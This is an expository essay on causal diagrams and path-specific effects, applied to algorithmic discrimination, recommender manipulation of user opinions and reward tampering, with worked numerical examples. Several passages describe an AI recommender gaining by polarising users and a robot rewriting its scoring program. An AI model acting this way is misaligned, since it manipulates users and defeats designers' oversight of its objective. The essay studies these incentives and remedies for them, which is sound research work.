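# Forbidden Causal Paths in Discrimination, Manipulation and Reward Tampering

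## The claim of a shared structure and the causal tools behind it

A causal diagram is a set of variables with arrows between them, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Statisticians and computer scientists use these diagrams to work out what would happen if something changed, and along which paths the change would have its effects. Some also mark certain paths as forbidden. A forbidden path is a causal path along which someone considers influence morally wrong, even if the same influence would be acceptable along another path.

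Researchers have drawn at least three kinds of wrong as forbidden paths in causal diagrams. An admissions officer discriminates when he marks down one of two equally good applications because a woman sent it. The forbidden path runs from the applicant's gender to the decision. A social media feed manipulates a user when it shows him posts that make him angry because angry users click more predictably. The path runs from the choice of posts, through the user's opinions, to the clicks that count as the system's success. A cleaning robot that earns points for clean rooms tampers with its reward when it rewrites the program that counts the points. The path runs from the robot's action, through the scoring process, to the score.

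### What a shared structure could mean

The three causal diagrams look alike, which may suggest that discrimination, manipulation and reward tampering are three cases of one thing. The most modest version of this claim is that they share a language, so one kind of diagram, with one set of definitions, can describe all three wrongs. It could also be a claim about method, that a test which detects one of the wrongs, or a repair which removes it, works on the others too. Or it could be a claim about morality, that whatever makes it wrong for gender to sway an admission also makes it wrong for a recommender to work through its user's opinions, or for a robot to tamper with its own score. One of these claims can easily be true without the others. Equations of the same form describe water in pipes and current in wires, for example, but knowing how to repair a pipe doesn't teach someone how to repair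 a fuse.

Some researchers explicitly defend the shared language. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers "a common language for incentive analysis" and applies it to two examples: a university that wants to predict applicants' grades without treating people differently by gender or race, and a recommender that should suit its users' interests without polarising them to get more clicks. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) had already paired unfair prediction with control of a user's preferences. By 2026 the pairing was common enough to appear as background in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), which lists reward tampering, proxies for protected categories, polarising recommenders and manipulation among the uses of one family of models.

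The best evidence for a shared remedy covers two of the three wrongs. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a single training objective that counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through some protected part of the world, and applies it to both preference manipulation and reward tampering. The paper does not apply it to discrimination, and the earlier uses of path-specific effects it cites are mainly medical.

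The phrase that sounds most like a general theory, "impermissible causal pathways", comes from a fairness paper, *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019), where every such pathway starts at a sensitive feature such as race or gender. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* does not defend the view of fairness behind the phrase, citing lack of space. Farquhar and colleagues use moral language when they write that an agent should not treat certain parts of the world as "a means to an end", but they do not apply the idea to discrimination. None of these authors argues that discrimination, manipulation and reward tampering are wrong for the same reason. The notation suggests this conjecture, but it still needs an argument.

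The causal tools are older than either application. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), which first appeared in 2001, contains the central definition. Fairness researchers took up causal methods in 2017 and 2018, after it had become clear that purely statistical fairness criteria conflict with one another, as *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) briefly recounts. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) recast discrimination as a causal question. Nabi and Shpitser's *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) and Silvia Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) then examined effects along particular paths. The analysis of AI incentives followed with *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), which cited papers on both path-specific fairness and reward tampering.

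### Structural causal models

The standard teaching example for this is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley. In the autumn of 1973, it admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. Officials feared a lawsuit and asked the statistician Peter Bickel to look at the data. The Refsmmat Report's *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) points out that nobody sued, although many textbooks report that somebody did. Bickel and his colleagues found little evidence of bias against women within departments, and found that women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

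An invented version with two departments makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, with these probabilities:

| | Applies to easy department | Applies to hard department | Admitted if easy | Admitted if hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Women | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The penalty of 0.05 for women in each department is made up for this example. If anything, Berkeley's departments slightly favored women.

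A structural causal model of this case needs three variables: gender G, department D and admission A. Department and admission are each computed by a function of their direct causes and a random term, which represents everything the model leaves out. Gender has no causes inside the model, so its random term alone determines it. The random terms are independent, and the causal arrows form no cycles.

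Suppose the random terms for department and admission are each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A man applies to the hard department if his department number is below 0.3, and a woman applies if hers is below 0.7. The committee admits an applicant whose admission number is below the rate in the table. These rules reproduce every figure above and also determine what would have happened to each individual under other circumstances, which the table alone can't do.

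An intervention, written do(D = hard), replaces the function for one variable with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. This differs from observing that D is hard. Of the applicants observed in the hard department, 70% are women, because women choose it more often. If a rule sent every applicant to the hard department, half the applicants there would be women. The intervention removes the influence of D's causes, so the value of D no longer gives evidence about them.

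Department is a mediator here, a variable through which gender influences admission. Gender affects admission by two causal paths, the direct path G → A and the indirect path G → D → A. A path is causal only if all its arrows point forward. DeepMind (2019) illustrates this rule with a similar college example that adds the applicant's qualifications, Q. The path G → D → A ← Q connects gender and qualifications in the diagram, but neither influences the other along it.

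Separating the two paths takes a nested counterfactual, a hypothetical inside a hypothetical. A(woman, D(man)) is the admission result for an applicant whom the committee treats as a woman, but who applies to the department that the same person would have chosen as a man. An applicant with a department number of 0.5 and an admission number of 0.4 applies to the easy department as a man and gets in. As a woman, she applies to the hard one, where the cut-off is 0.25, and the committee rejects her. In the nested case, the committee treats her as a woman in the easy department, where the cut-off is 0.55, and she gets in. Her rejection therefore came entirely through the choice of department. If her admission number were 0.57 instead, the committee would reject her as a woman even in the easy department, but would admit the same person there as a man.

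(Whether anybody could change a person's gender and leave those random numbers untouched is a real difficulty. The formalism assumes it.)

### Effects along a path

Averaging over all applicants turns these comparisons into effects. Men are admitted at a rate of 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.51, and women at 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.34. Measured against men as the baseline, the total effect of being a woman is 0.34 − 0.51 = −0.17.

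The natural direct effect compares A(woman, D(man)) with the baseline of 0.51. Departments stay as men would choose them and only the committee's treatment changes, which gives 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.46, a drop of 0.05. The natural indirect effect compares A(man, D(woman)) with the same baseline. The committee treats everyone as a man while departments shift to those that women choose, which gives 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.39, a drop of 0.12. Pearl interprets both effects in a parallel hiring case. The direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though they were women's. The indirect effect is the change if men had women's distribution of qualifications and employers still treated them as men.

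The natural direct effect holds the mediator at the value it would take for each person without the treatment. The controlled direct effect, as Pearl calls it, fixes the mediator at a single value for everybody. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. Without the drug the patient takes no aspirin, and with aspirin held at that level the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If the patient is given aspirin regardless, the drug works, so a controlled direct effect exists. Indirect effects have no controlled version, because fixing variables can block a path through a mediator but can't block the direct arrow from cause to outcome. Before Pearl's paper, this had led people to doubt that "indirect effect" had any practical meaning.

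In the invented case, the direct effect of −0.05 and the indirect effect of −0.12 add up to the total of −0.17, but only because of the numbers chosen. Suppose the easy department admits women and men alike at 0.60, while the hard department admits women at 0.20 and men at 0.30. The total effect becomes −0.19. The direct effect is −0.03, because only three in ten men apply to the hard department, where women are penalized, and the indirect effect is still −0.12. The remaining −0.04 belongs to neither path alone, since it arises when the penalty and the women's pattern of applications occur together. With women as the baseline, the direct effect of changing from women to men is 0.07. Pearl proves that the total always equals the indirect effect minus this reversed direct effect, which here gives −0.12 − 0.07 = −0.19.

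So how much of a gap is attributed to direct treatment can depend on the direction of the comparison. In *Path-Specific Effects*, Weinberger argues that both directions correspond to sensible questions, asked by different people. His example is the contraceptive pill, which raises the risk of thrombosis through a chemical in the blood and lowers it by preventing pregnancy, itself a cause of thrombosis. A woman who doesn't take the pill may ask how it would change her risk if her chance of pregnancy stayed as it is. A woman who takes it may ask how stopping would change her risk if her chance of pregnancy stayed as low as the pill has made it. The answers can differ when the pill and pregnancy interact.

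With several mediators, "direct" and "indirect" become too coarse, and Pearl's general definition of a path-specific effect takes over. It goes as follows:

1. Choose a baseline value x\* for the cause X, and a new value x to compare with it.
2. Choose a set of arrows, g, that contains the paths of interest.
3. In the function for each variable, let every direct cause whose arrow belongs to g enter with its current value. Let every other direct cause enter with the value it would have had under x\*.
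4. Compute the total effect of moving from x\* to x in this altered model.

The result is the effect of x on the outcome Y along g, relative to x\*. In symbols, SE_g(x, x\*; Y, u) in the original model M equals TE(x, x\*; Y, u) in the altered model M_g\*, where SE is the path-specific effect, TE is the total effect and u is one setting of the random terms. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* describes this more simply as giving the cause its "active" value along the chosen paths and its baseline value everywhere else.

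The general definition covers some effects that cannot be measured. Suppose gender influences which subjects pupils take at school, gender and subjects both influence the choice of department, and subjects and department both influence admission. Isolating the path from gender through subjects and then department to admission requires giving the function for department the subjects an applicant would take as a woman, and the function for admission the subjects the same applicant would take as a man. No experiment on these variables can give one person both school records. Pearl notes that data cannot determine an effect with this structure even when the random terms are independent, so that there is no hidden common cause. Farquhar and colleagues meet the same obstacle with AI agents that act over many steps, and use simulation and further assumptions to get round it.

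### The verdict depends on the path

In the university example, women face a 0.05 penalty in both departments. If only the direct arrow is forbidden, only that 0.05 counts as wrong. The university can correct it by admitting women at the men's rate in each department, which raises women's overall rate from 0.34 to 0.39. The committee is not at fault for the remaining gap of 0.12. If the path through department is also forbidden, the whole gap of 0.17 counts as wrong, and equal treatment within departments leaves 0.12 of it in place.

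The model doesn't determine which description is right. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) treats the direct path as certainly unfair but allows that the path through department could be fair or unfair. The answer depends largely on why women apply to the hard department. They may like what it teaches, or they may have heard about the easy department's record of treating women badly. Both explanations fit the same arrows and the same numbers.

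The choice of which paths to forbid can even reverse which group counts as the victim. If each department in the invented case instead favoured women by 0.05, which is nearer to what the real Berkeley data suggest, women would be admitted at a rate of 0.44 and men still at 0.51. Someone who forbids only the direct arrow would then find discrimination of 0.05 against men, while someone who forbids both paths would find discrimination of 0.07 against women.

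Nabi and colleagues write that which pathways are impermissible depends on the domain and on what the variables mean, and they expect to need guidance from policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public. Their example is a hotline for reports of child abuse, whose staff decide which families a caseworker should visit. They reject any direct influence of race on that decision, but think it may be permissible for race to influence it indirectly, through behaviour that really does predict abuse. The mathematics takes the list of forbidden paths as an input, so any single moral reason behind all such lists would have to come from outside it.

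### Decisions and goals in the diagram

Manipulation and reward tampering both involve an agent pursuing a goal, which an ordinary structural causal model does not explicitly represent. A causal influence diagram adds decision nodes and utility nodes to the ordinary variables, and the agent tries to maximize the sum of the utilities. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it acts. A decision node has no function until the agent supplies a policy, which maps its observations to actions. Once the policy is fixed, the result is an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and nested counterfactuals work as before.

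This lets a researcher ask what every optimal policy would do without examining the internals of the system that carries it out. The researcher must assume that the system is competent enough for optimal behaviour to be a fair guide to what it does. The researcher must also know which arrows belong in the diagram, although Everitt and colleagues point out that many of them follow directly from how the designers built the agent and its goal.

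The recommender has the same triangular structure as the admissions example, since the posts P influence the user's opinions O, and both influence the clicks C. The nested counterfactual C(p, O(q)) denotes the clicks that posts p would receive if the user's opinions were those that different posts q would have produced. Everitt and colleagues use this expression to define an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent can gain by influencing a variable on the way to its goal. They note that it corresponds to Pearl's natural indirect effect, the same kind of quantity as the −0.12 effect through department in the admissions example. The cleaning robot also has this structure, with its action in place of posts, the scoring program in place of opinions and the score in place of clicks.

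That is good evidence for a shared language, not just similar diagrams. But the cases differ in which paths are objectionable. In the admissions triangle, almost everyone condemns the direct arrow, and the dispute is over the indirect path. In the recommender, the direct arrow is the service the user came for, and the indirect path is the manipulation. The decision also comes at the end of the suspect path in admissions but at the start in the other two cases. Everitt and colleagues therefore use a separate concept, the response incentive, for their grade-prediction example. A response incentive exists when every optimal policy changes its decision in response to a given variable. They leave a path-specific version, which would match path-specific fairness, to future work.

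## Discrimination as influence from a protected attribute

Fairness researchers who use causal models define discrimination by the effect of a protected attribute, such as race or gender, on a decision or the prediction behind it. The strictest definition forbids any such effect, while others make exceptions for particular variables or paths.

### Forbidding the whole effect

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, count a prediction as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other observed features, and Ŷ(a′) the prediction under do(A = a′). The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every possible prediction y and every other value a′,

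P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides describe the same person, who actually has features x and attribute a. To compute the right-hand side, a researcher infers the likely values of the unobserved background factors U for this person, sets the attribute to a′, and then recomputes everything the attribute influences while keeping U fixed.

Their main example is car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to buy red cars. Members of one race like red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. To use invented numbers, suppose a driver's taste for red, X, equals aggressiveness, U, plus 1 for members of that race. Two drivers with an aggressiveness of 2, only the second of whom belongs to that race, then have tastes for red of 2 and 3. An insurer who looks only at their cars will charge the second driver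 more because of race. An insurer who also knows their race can subtract the 1 and charge them the same. In a linear model, an ordinary regression on both race and car colour makes this correction automatically. Leaving race out of the data to avoid using it therefore creates the unfairness.

The corrected formula, X − A, uses race explicitly. Race raises the price along the path through the car and lowers it by the same amount along the direct path, so the two effects cancel. Counterfactual fairness therefore requires the combined effect of all paths to be zero, but allows individual paths to have an effect. Someone who objects to any direct use of race would reject this formula, even though it treats the two drivers alike.

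Kusner and colleagues considered a weaker rule that compares only average predictions under do(A = a) and do(A = a′). They rejected it because a system could pass while strongly favouring half of a group because of their race and strongly penalising the other half. But protecting individuals requires stronger assumptions. Infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, and they can imply different counterfactual outcomes for the same person, so even experiments on every variable couldn't fully confirm the model.

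The definition also forbids predictions from reflecting real differences between groups when the protected attribute causes those differences. Suppose prejudiced employers turn away qualified applicants of one race, and people without jobs default on loans more often. Race then influences default through employment. A bank that predicted every default perfectly would violate counterfactual fairness, because some customers who defaulted would have kept up their payments if they had been of another race.

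### Resolving variables and proxies

Many people think that some of an attribute's influence is acceptable, as with the choice of department in the Berkeley case. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* handles this by labelling some variables as resolving, meaning that the attribute influences them in a way the user accepts as non-discriminatory. A prediction exhibits unresolved discrimination if a causal path runs from the attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. If department is resolving, only the direct arrow from gender to admission is a problem, but if no variable is resolving, every path from gender to admission is a problem.

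The paper calls this the skeptic's view, since it condemns every path that nobody has justified. On the opposite, benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy, a variable such as a person's name that depends on the attribute and shouldn't affect the prediction. A predictor R exhibits no proxy discrimination if, for all values p and p′ of the proxy P,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)).

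An employer can test this by changing the names on applications, whereas it's unclear what changing an applicant's race would even mean.

In a linear model the repair is short. Suppose a company predicts performance from an applicant's name P and interview score X, where X = αA + βP + N and N is random noise. Its predictor is R = λ₁P + λ₂X. Setting the name to p and substituting gives

R = (λ₁ + λ₂β)p + λ₂(αA + N).

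The name has no net effect on the score if λ₁ = −λ₂β, which gives R = λ₂(X − βP). If interviewers give two extra points to people with certain names, the company subtracts them. The attribute still influences the score through αA, which is permissible under the benevolent view.

The skeptic's repair is harder. Suppose a resolving variable, such as a qualification E, replaces the name, so that X = αA + βE + N. The company should remove αA and keep βE. If it doesn't know A, it has no general way to subtract αA, and the obvious safe choice is to ignore the interview score. This also discards the qualification's legitimate influence on the score. If the company does know A, it can include A with a coefficient of −λ₂α, which exactly cancels the contribution of αA. As in the insurance example, the repair requires information that a procedure blind to race or gender would exclude.

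Data alone generally cannot show whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, either. The paper constructs two models that produce identical data. In one, the attribute influences a feature and the feature determines the outcome. In the other, the attribute influences the outcome, and the feature is the sum of the attribute and a noisy measurement of that outcome. If the feature is resolving, the best predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination in one model but not the other. Statistical criteria that depend only on the data must give the same result for both.

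### Forbidding particular paths

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a college admissions example in which labels on variables are too coarse. Race A influences an applicant's educational opportunities E. Opportunities influence both academic preparation M and admissions test score T, and preparation also influences the score. The committee sees only race and score when it makes its decision D. Preparation and admission then influence whether the student graduates.

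The committee might accept the path A → E → M → T → D, since students from better schools are better prepared, but forbid A → E → T → D, which may reflect coaching for the test or cultural bias in it. Both paths run through the test score, so labelling the score can't distinguish them. Labelling preparation as resolving would, but it would also classify the direct arrow from race to the decision as discriminatory, and a committee with an affirmative action policy may want to keep that arrow.

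With the random terms set to zero, the paper's equations for the simulated college are simple. Opportunities are 1 for group a₀ and 0 for the disadvantaged group a₁. Preparation equals opportunities. The test score is

T = 50 + 4E + 4M + E × M.

To find what would have happened to an applicant from a₁ if her race had been different along the forbidden path only:

1. Compute her actual values. E and M are both 0, so she scores 50.
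2. Change her race to a₀ and pass the change on to opportunities, so that E becomes 1.
3. Leave preparation at 0, because the arrow from opportunities to preparation is not on the forbidden path.
4. Recompute the score with the new opportunities and the old preparation, which gives 50 + 4 = 54.
5. Show the committee the new score together with her actual race, because the direct arrow from race to the decision is not on the forbidden path either.

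| | Actual values | Race changed along the forbidden path | Race changed along all paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities used for the score | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Preparation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Test score | 50 | 54 | 59 |
| Race the committee sees | a₁ | a₁ | a₀ |

If the committee admits applicants from a₁ who score at least 52, it rejects her at 50 but would have admitted her at 54, so the forbidden path caused her rejection.

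Path-specific fairness generalises this comparison. Let Π be the set of forbidden paths and D(Π, a′) the decision when race changes to a′ along those paths alone. The policy is fair if, for every a′,

E[D(Π, a′) | W] = E[D | W],

where E[ ] denotes an average and W is the set of observed features within which the comparison must hold. If Π contains every path and W contains everything the committee sees, this is counterfactual fairness again. If W contains less, the committee only has to satisfy the equation on average within broader groups of applicants, which turns out to matter a great deal.

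### Building a fair predictor

One approach is to constrain the forbidden effect during training. As Nabi and colleagues summarise it, *Fair Inference On Outcomes* defines a "fair world" as the probability distribution closest to the real one, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, among those in which the forbidden effects are zero. In practice, the researcher fits the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the data most probable among those that keep the estimated effects within set bounds. But new applicants still come from the real world, so when Nabi and Shpitser classify a new person, they average over some of the variables instead of using that person's own values for them.

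Nabi and colleagues extend the method from predictions to policies, where the decision affects what happens next. In the child-abuse hotline example, they constrain race's direct effect on who gets a visit and its effect on whether a family is later separated, including the part that runs through the hotline's decision. The agency controls the visits but not everything that follows, so its policy has to keep these effects at zero given how the rest of the system behaves.

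The other approach is to correct the affected variables when making a prediction. Kusner and colleagues infer each person's background factors from the observed data and train a predictor on those factors, along with any features that the attribute doesn't influence. For a new person, they infer the factors again and average the predictions over the plausible values. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* that Chiappa's method also infers hidden variables before it predicts.

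Kusner and colleagues tried their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. They believed that race and sex had biased all of these, so they couldn't use any of the features directly. One of their models assumed that an unobserved factor, the student's knowledge, affected the scores and grades. Another regressed each score or grade on race and sex and kept the residual, the part that race and sex didn't predict. The root mean squared error was 0.873 for a predictor that used everything and 0.894 for one that only left out race and sex. It was 0.929 for the knowledge model and 0.918 for the residual model, which makes stronger assumptions.

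Fairness added about 5 or 6% to the error. But the error was measured against first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues also consider biased. Some of the added error therefore comes from not reproducing that bias, and the experiment can't show how much.

### A rule that every stakeholder dislikes

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a more serious objection. They prove that counterfactually fair and path-specifically fair policies are almost always strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that every stakeholder in a large class prefers the same feasible alternative.

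In the college example, the stakeholders value admitting an applicant with observed features x at

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to a₁, otherwise 0).

They may disagree about λ, the value of diversity, as long as none of them gives it a negative value.

The theorem assumes that the college can admit only a limited share of applicants. It also assumes that all stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each racial group, though not on how to weigh one group against another. The values they assign to applicants must vary continuously, with no large clumps at a single value. The fairness condition must hold separately within a finite number of classes of applicants, at least two of which contain members of every racial group. "Almost always" here means that exceptions exist but are as rare among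 possible populations as single points are on a line.

The proof works by counting equations. Stakeholders who agree on the ranking within each group will all want the college to take the best applicants from each group first. An efficient policy therefore sets one cut-off per group, which gives the college only two numbers to choose when there are two groups. The limit on places and the fairness condition together impose more than two equations. Two cut-offs might satisfy them all by coincidence, but a small change in the population would undo that coincidence.

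If the fairness condition must hold for every combination of race and test score, the simulated college has to admit all applicants with the same probability. It has 100,000 applicants and places for half of them, so it has to decide each application by coin toss.

To see why, take the combination of race and score with the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance across all the scores these applicants might have had in the other group. An average can equal the highest chance only if every chance in it does. So if every score was possible for these applicants in the other group, everyone in that group must have the highest chance too. The same argument, starting from the other group, then gives everyone in the first group the highest chance.

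That argument requires applicants with the same score to differ widely in the scores they would have had if their race were different, as they do in the simulation. When race changes from a₁ to a₀ along the forbidden path, the score rises by 4 + M, and applicants with the same score vary in preparation. If the score changed by the same amount c for everyone, the college could satisfy the rule without a lottery by setting the two groups' cut-offs c points apart. The residual method for law students avoids the lottery only by assuming that race shifts grades by constant amounts, an assumption that Nilforoshan and colleagues think will rarely hold in practice.

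The college could easily improve on the lottery by keeping the number of students from each group the same but admitting the highest scorers within each group. Diversity wouldn't change and more students would graduate, so every stakeholder in the model would be happier. The people the lottery harms include well-prepared applicants from a₁, the group the rule was supposed to protect.

Defenders can reply that a constraint on treatment was never meant to maximise outcomes. Nilforoshan and colleagues themselves connect these definitions to the legal idea of disparate treatment, and they propose a consequentialist alternative, in which a designer chooses the policy with the best expected results. Every stakeholder in their theorem cares about whom the college admits and none cares how race entered the decision. A rule against using illegally obtained evidence would look just as bad to stakeholders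 who cared only about correct verdicts. On this reply, the theorem shows that the constraint has a price, which its defenders can accept. They can add, with Kusner and colleagues, that recorded outcomes may carry the marks of past injustice, so that a policy which produces more graduates isn't necessarily a fairer one. (That addition helps less with diversity, which the dominated policies also reduce.)

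The reply is a good answer to Pareto dominance in general, but it doesn't justify the lottery. The committee forbade one path because it wanted scores to reflect preparation rather than coaching. A lottery ignores preparation, so it fails by the committee's own standard as well as a consequentialist's. The main fault is requiring the equation to hold at every combination of race and score. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that some versions of path-specific fairness, including Nabi and Shpitser's, condition on less information and avoid the lottery result, though they expect that policies under those versions will usually still be Pareto dominated.

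### The price of each path

A lottery can count as fair partly because path-specific fairness places no requirements on the allowed paths. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) adds the requirement that the attribute's effect on the prediction along an allowed path equal its effect on the real outcome along the same path. A lottery fails this test because differences in preparation affect who graduates but not who gets in. In the simulated college, only a lottery satisfies the strict rule for the forbidden path, so no policy can meet both requirements.

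Plečko and Bareinboim argue that statistical parity and predictive parity are ends of a range, and that the choice of allowed paths determines where a particular rule falls between them. In their approach, forbidding every path leads to statistical parity, where predictions are independent of the attribute. If every path is allowed, the result is predictive parity, where people with the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group. No predictor can satisfy both unless the outcome is unrelated to the attribute.

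Closing a path also costs accuracy, and Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, work out how much each one costs. They define the path-specific excess loss as the increase in prediction error when a predictor that already removes the effects in a set S must remove those in a larger set S′:

PSEL(S → S′) = E[L(Ŷ with S′ removed, Y)] − E[L(Ŷ with S removed, Y)],

where L is the loss, the measure of how wrong a prediction is.

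Their linear example has an attribute X that is 1 for half the population and 0 for the rest, a mediator W = βX + noise, and an outcome Y = αX + γW + noise. The unconstrained predictor is αX + γW. Closing the direct path removes αX, so predictions for half the population are off by a further α, and the mean squared error rises by α²/2. Closing the indirect path as well removes γW and leaves a prediction of zero for everyone.

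If α, β and γ are all 1 and the noise in W has a variance of 1, closing the direct path first raises the loss by 0.5, and then closing the indirect path raises it by another 2.5. In the opposite order, each path adds 1.5. The total increase is 3 either way (the paper's formula gives 2.5 because it mistakenly halves the term αβγ), but the increase from closing a path depends on which others are already closed. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore average over all possible orders, which here attributes an increase of 1 to the direct path and 2 to the indirect path.

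The excess loss also depends on the definition of fairness. The predictor W − X cancels the attribute's influence through the mediator in the same way as the corrected insurance formula, and it keeps the part of W unrelated to the attribute. It satisfies counterfactual fairness, since the total effect is zero, but not a stricter rule that requires the direct and indirect effects each to be zero. Its excess loss is 2, compared with 3 under the stricter rule.

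To measure the trade-offs on real data, Plečko and Bareinboim train neural networks with a penalty that grows with the square of any departure from the required effects. They use separate data to find the smallest penalty that keeps the predictor within statistical error of the fairness requirements. They also remove a "spurious" effect, an association between the attribute and the outcome that arises from background factors such as age, not from a causal path starting at the attribute.

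With American census data from 2018, they predicted government employees' salaries and treated gender as the protected attribute. Removing the indirect effect, through marital status, education and work, increased the error most. Removing the direct effect gave the largest reduction in the gap between men's and women's predicted pay for each unit of added error. In the COMPAS data on reoffending in Broward County, Florida, with race as the protected attribute, the direct effect played almost no part in prediction. Removing the indirect effect, through criminal record and the degree of the charge, reduced the model's ability to rank reoffenders above others by about 12% and the racial gap by about 5%. Removing the spurious effect reduced ranking ability by about 6% and the gap by about 3%, a slightly larger reduction in the gap relative to the ranking ability lost.

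Some earlier studies found that enforcing fairness reduces accuracy little or not at all. Plečko and Bareinboim explain that many of them used equalised odds, which requires predictions to be independent of group among people with the same outcome. A perfect predictor always meets that condition, so a very good one loses little accuracy by meeting it. But a perfect predictor can violate causal rules, as in the example of the bank that predicts every default.

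Comparing every pair of values quickly becomes impractical for attributes such as age, so Edström and colleagues use derivatives instead. For each arrow on a path, the derivative measures how fast the later variable changes as the earlier one does. Multiplying the derivatives along the path gives the whole path's influence. On a forbidden path, this product must be zero for every value of the variables. On an allowed path, each arrow's derivative must match the corresponding one in the real process, on average over the noise. In their COMPAS example, age and race may influence the risk score through the number of prior offences but not directly.

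A product is zero only if one of its factors is, so closing a forbidden path means cutting at least one of its arrows. An allowed path must keep all of its arrows. If every arrow on a forbidden path also belongs to some allowed path that carries real influence, no predictor can satisfy both requirements. Edström and colleagues propose a tuning algorithm that offers a compromise in such conflicts, but the user must decide how much allowed influence to give up to weaken the forbidden influence.

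## Manipulation as influence through a person's preferences

A recommender rewarded for clicks can get more of them by showing people what they already like or by changing what they like. To separate the two, Everitt and colleagues add the user's original opinions and the system's model of those opinions to the causal diagram of posts, opinions and clicks. The system can observe only this model when it chooses posts. The posts and the original opinions together determine the user's later, influenced opinions.

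### When changing the user pays

Suppose the system shows a user one post today and he comes back tomorrow. A neutral post earns 0.5 clicks on average today and leaves his opinions alone, so tomorrow brings 0.5 again. A polarising post earns only 0.4 today, but it hardens his opinions, and a user with hardened opinions clicks more reliably. Tomorrow brings 0.8. (The figures are invented, and to keep things simple today's clicks depend only on the post and tomorrow's only on his opinions.)

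| Post | Opinions | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | As the neutral post leaves them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Polarising | As the polarising post leaves them | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Polarising | As the neutral post would leave them | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Neutral | As the polarising post would leave them | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The first two rows show outcomes that can happen, and the last two show nested counterfactuals. With the user's opinions held fixed, the polarising post earns 0.9, which is 0.1 less than the neutral post, so its direct effect is −0.1. Its indirect effect, through his opinions, is 0.3. The best policy is to polarise, and its whole advantage comes through the change in the user's opinions.

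The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive makes the same comparison. With U for the total utility, and U(X(d)) for the utility if X alone took the value that another decision d would have given it, there is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X(d)) | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes].

Here the optimal policy earns 1.2, but it would earn 0.9 if the user's opinions stayed as the neutral post leaves them. This difference means the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

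Everitt and colleagues also prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. This can be checked without any numerical values. In the recommender's diagram, only the influenced opinions and the clicks meet this condition. The user's original opinions do not, even though the system would benefit from controlling them, because no directed path leads to them from the choice of posts.

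"Admits" here means only that at least one model with these arrows contains the incentive. Other models with the same arrows may not. If users with hardened opinions also clicked at a rate of 0.5, the diagram would be the same but there would be no incentive. The test is conclusive only when it finds no path, since then no choice of numbers can produce an incentive. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the test also can't compare the strength of different incentives.

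A system can have an incentive to harden opinions and still not polarise anyone. Suppose hardened opinions raised tomorrow's clicks only to 0.55. The polarising post would then earn 0.95 in total, so the system would choose the neutral post, which earns 1.0. By the definition it would still have an incentive, because the neutral post combined with hardened opinions would earn 1.05. But the polarising post would lose 0.1 clicks today to gain only 0.05 tomorrow.

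A system can also harden opinions without having an incentive to do so. If the polarising post were simply more popular, earning 0.6 today, and hardened opinions made no difference tomorrow, the system would still show the post and opinions would harden as a side effect. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude such side effects from their definition, which covers only influence that the system can use to achieve its objective. A user may care just as much about accidental influence.

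### Rewarding predicted clicks

In the proposed redesign, the designers train a separate model of the user's preferences, freeze it, and reward the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. In the invented case, the frozen model predicts 0.5 and 0.5 after the neutral post, and 0.4 and 0.5 after the polarising one, so the recommender chooses the neutral post. Posts still influence opinions, and opinions still influence real clicks, but real clicks no longer affect the reward, so no path leads from the decision through the user's opinions to the utility. The recommender keeps an instrumental control incentive on the predicted clicks, so it is still rewarded for finding posts that the model predicts the user will click.

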